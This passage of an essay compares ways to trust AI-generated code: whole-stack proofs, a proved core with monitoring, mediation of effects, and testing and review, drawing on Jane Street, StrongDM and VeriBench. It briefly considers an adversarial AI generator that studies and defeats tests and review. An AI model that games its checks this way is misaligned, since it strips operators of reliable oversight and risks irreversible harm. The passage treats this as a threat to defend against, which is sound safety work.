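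*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* questions how far down the stack a proof should go. A theorem can include the behaviour of the compiler and the chip, but its statement then becomes much longer, and somebody has to review it. It's also possible that nobody fully knows how the chip behaves. In the RowHammer attack, for example, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip changes data in neighbouring rows. De Moura's verified layers would reduce how much an operator has to take on trust, but the operator would still have to trust that, at the lowest layer, the mathematical model matches the physical machine.

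### The four views compared

The main alternative to proving more code is to control what code can do, as Hu and colleagues propose with their mediator. Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, would similarly permit an AI agent's action only if an automatic check has first proved it safe.

Others rely on testing and review, in different proportions. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) reports that at the security company StrongDM, agents write and test the software while people design specifications, choose test scenarios and watch the scores. *Now more than ever* (Minsky, 2026) describes nearly the opposite approach at the trading firm Jane Street, where type systems, tests and human code review have become more important since agents arrived, partly because people still need to understand the code.

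| View | Expected cost of proof | What somebody must specify | Assumed generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the whole stack (de Moura) | Near zero | Every critical layer | Fallible or adversarial |
| Prove a core, monitor the rest | Low enough for selected components | The core and its interface | Either for the core, mostly fallible for the shell |
| Mediate effects (Hu and colleagues) | Too high to repeat for each new version, or unreliable | The permitted effects | Adversarial |
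| Test and review (Minsky) | Not essential | Examples, types and scenarios | Fallible |

The views are more compatible than the table suggests. Jane Street had no interest in formal methods for 25 years, apart from special cases such as hardware. It is now building a formal methods team because, it says, agents have made proofs easier to produce and have written more code than people can comfortably check. It still considers tests very valuable.

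**The future cost of proof** is the disagreement that evidence is settling fastest. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to bring verification into the mainstream. AI models now verify small functions for about a dollar each, which supports him. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* claims that AI's ability to produce verified software is catching up with its ability to produce ordinary software, though the company sells verification. Jane Street finds that models still need human help with complex proofs. If costs keep falling, the core should grow, since operators would have less reason to leave a component in the shell merely because its proof is hard.

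**How much software people can specify** depends much less on AI's skill at proof. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, observes that production software seldom gets a formal model because writing and maintaining one has cost more than it returns. AI models can now draft specifications, but often the wrong ones. In *VeriBench* (2026), every file that Codex and Claude Code produced passed Lean's type checker, but at most about 16% of any tested system's theorems matched the reference theorems. The exact figure deserves little weight, because an AI judge estimated the matches and the one named model, Sonnet 4.6, is no longer current. *The Specification Spectrum* puts most Lean-based verification projects in the tens of thousands of lines. De Moura's list of targets is well chosen because cryptography, compression and network protocols have written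 standards, which a bank's settings page lacks. His programme and the split may end up verifying similar parts of software, since both would leave out whatever nobody can state precisely.

What an operator should do today depends most on whether the generator is adversarial. Jane Street complains that agents write overly complicated code full of odd bugs, which describes a fallible author. For such an author, types, tests and careful review are a reasonable choice wherever mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. These checks are a weak defence against an author who studies them, and the operator then needs proof or mediation for irreversible effects.

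Hu and colleagues combine verification with mediation, but they want safety to depend on the mediator alone, so that a mistaken proof leads to a refused request rather than a destroyed disk. They accept that verification makes generated code more useful, because a proved driver will usually propose the right effect and the mediator will seldom have to refuse it. In the payment service, the generator could likewise prove as much of the program as possible, and the mediator would still check each payment as if none of it had been proved.
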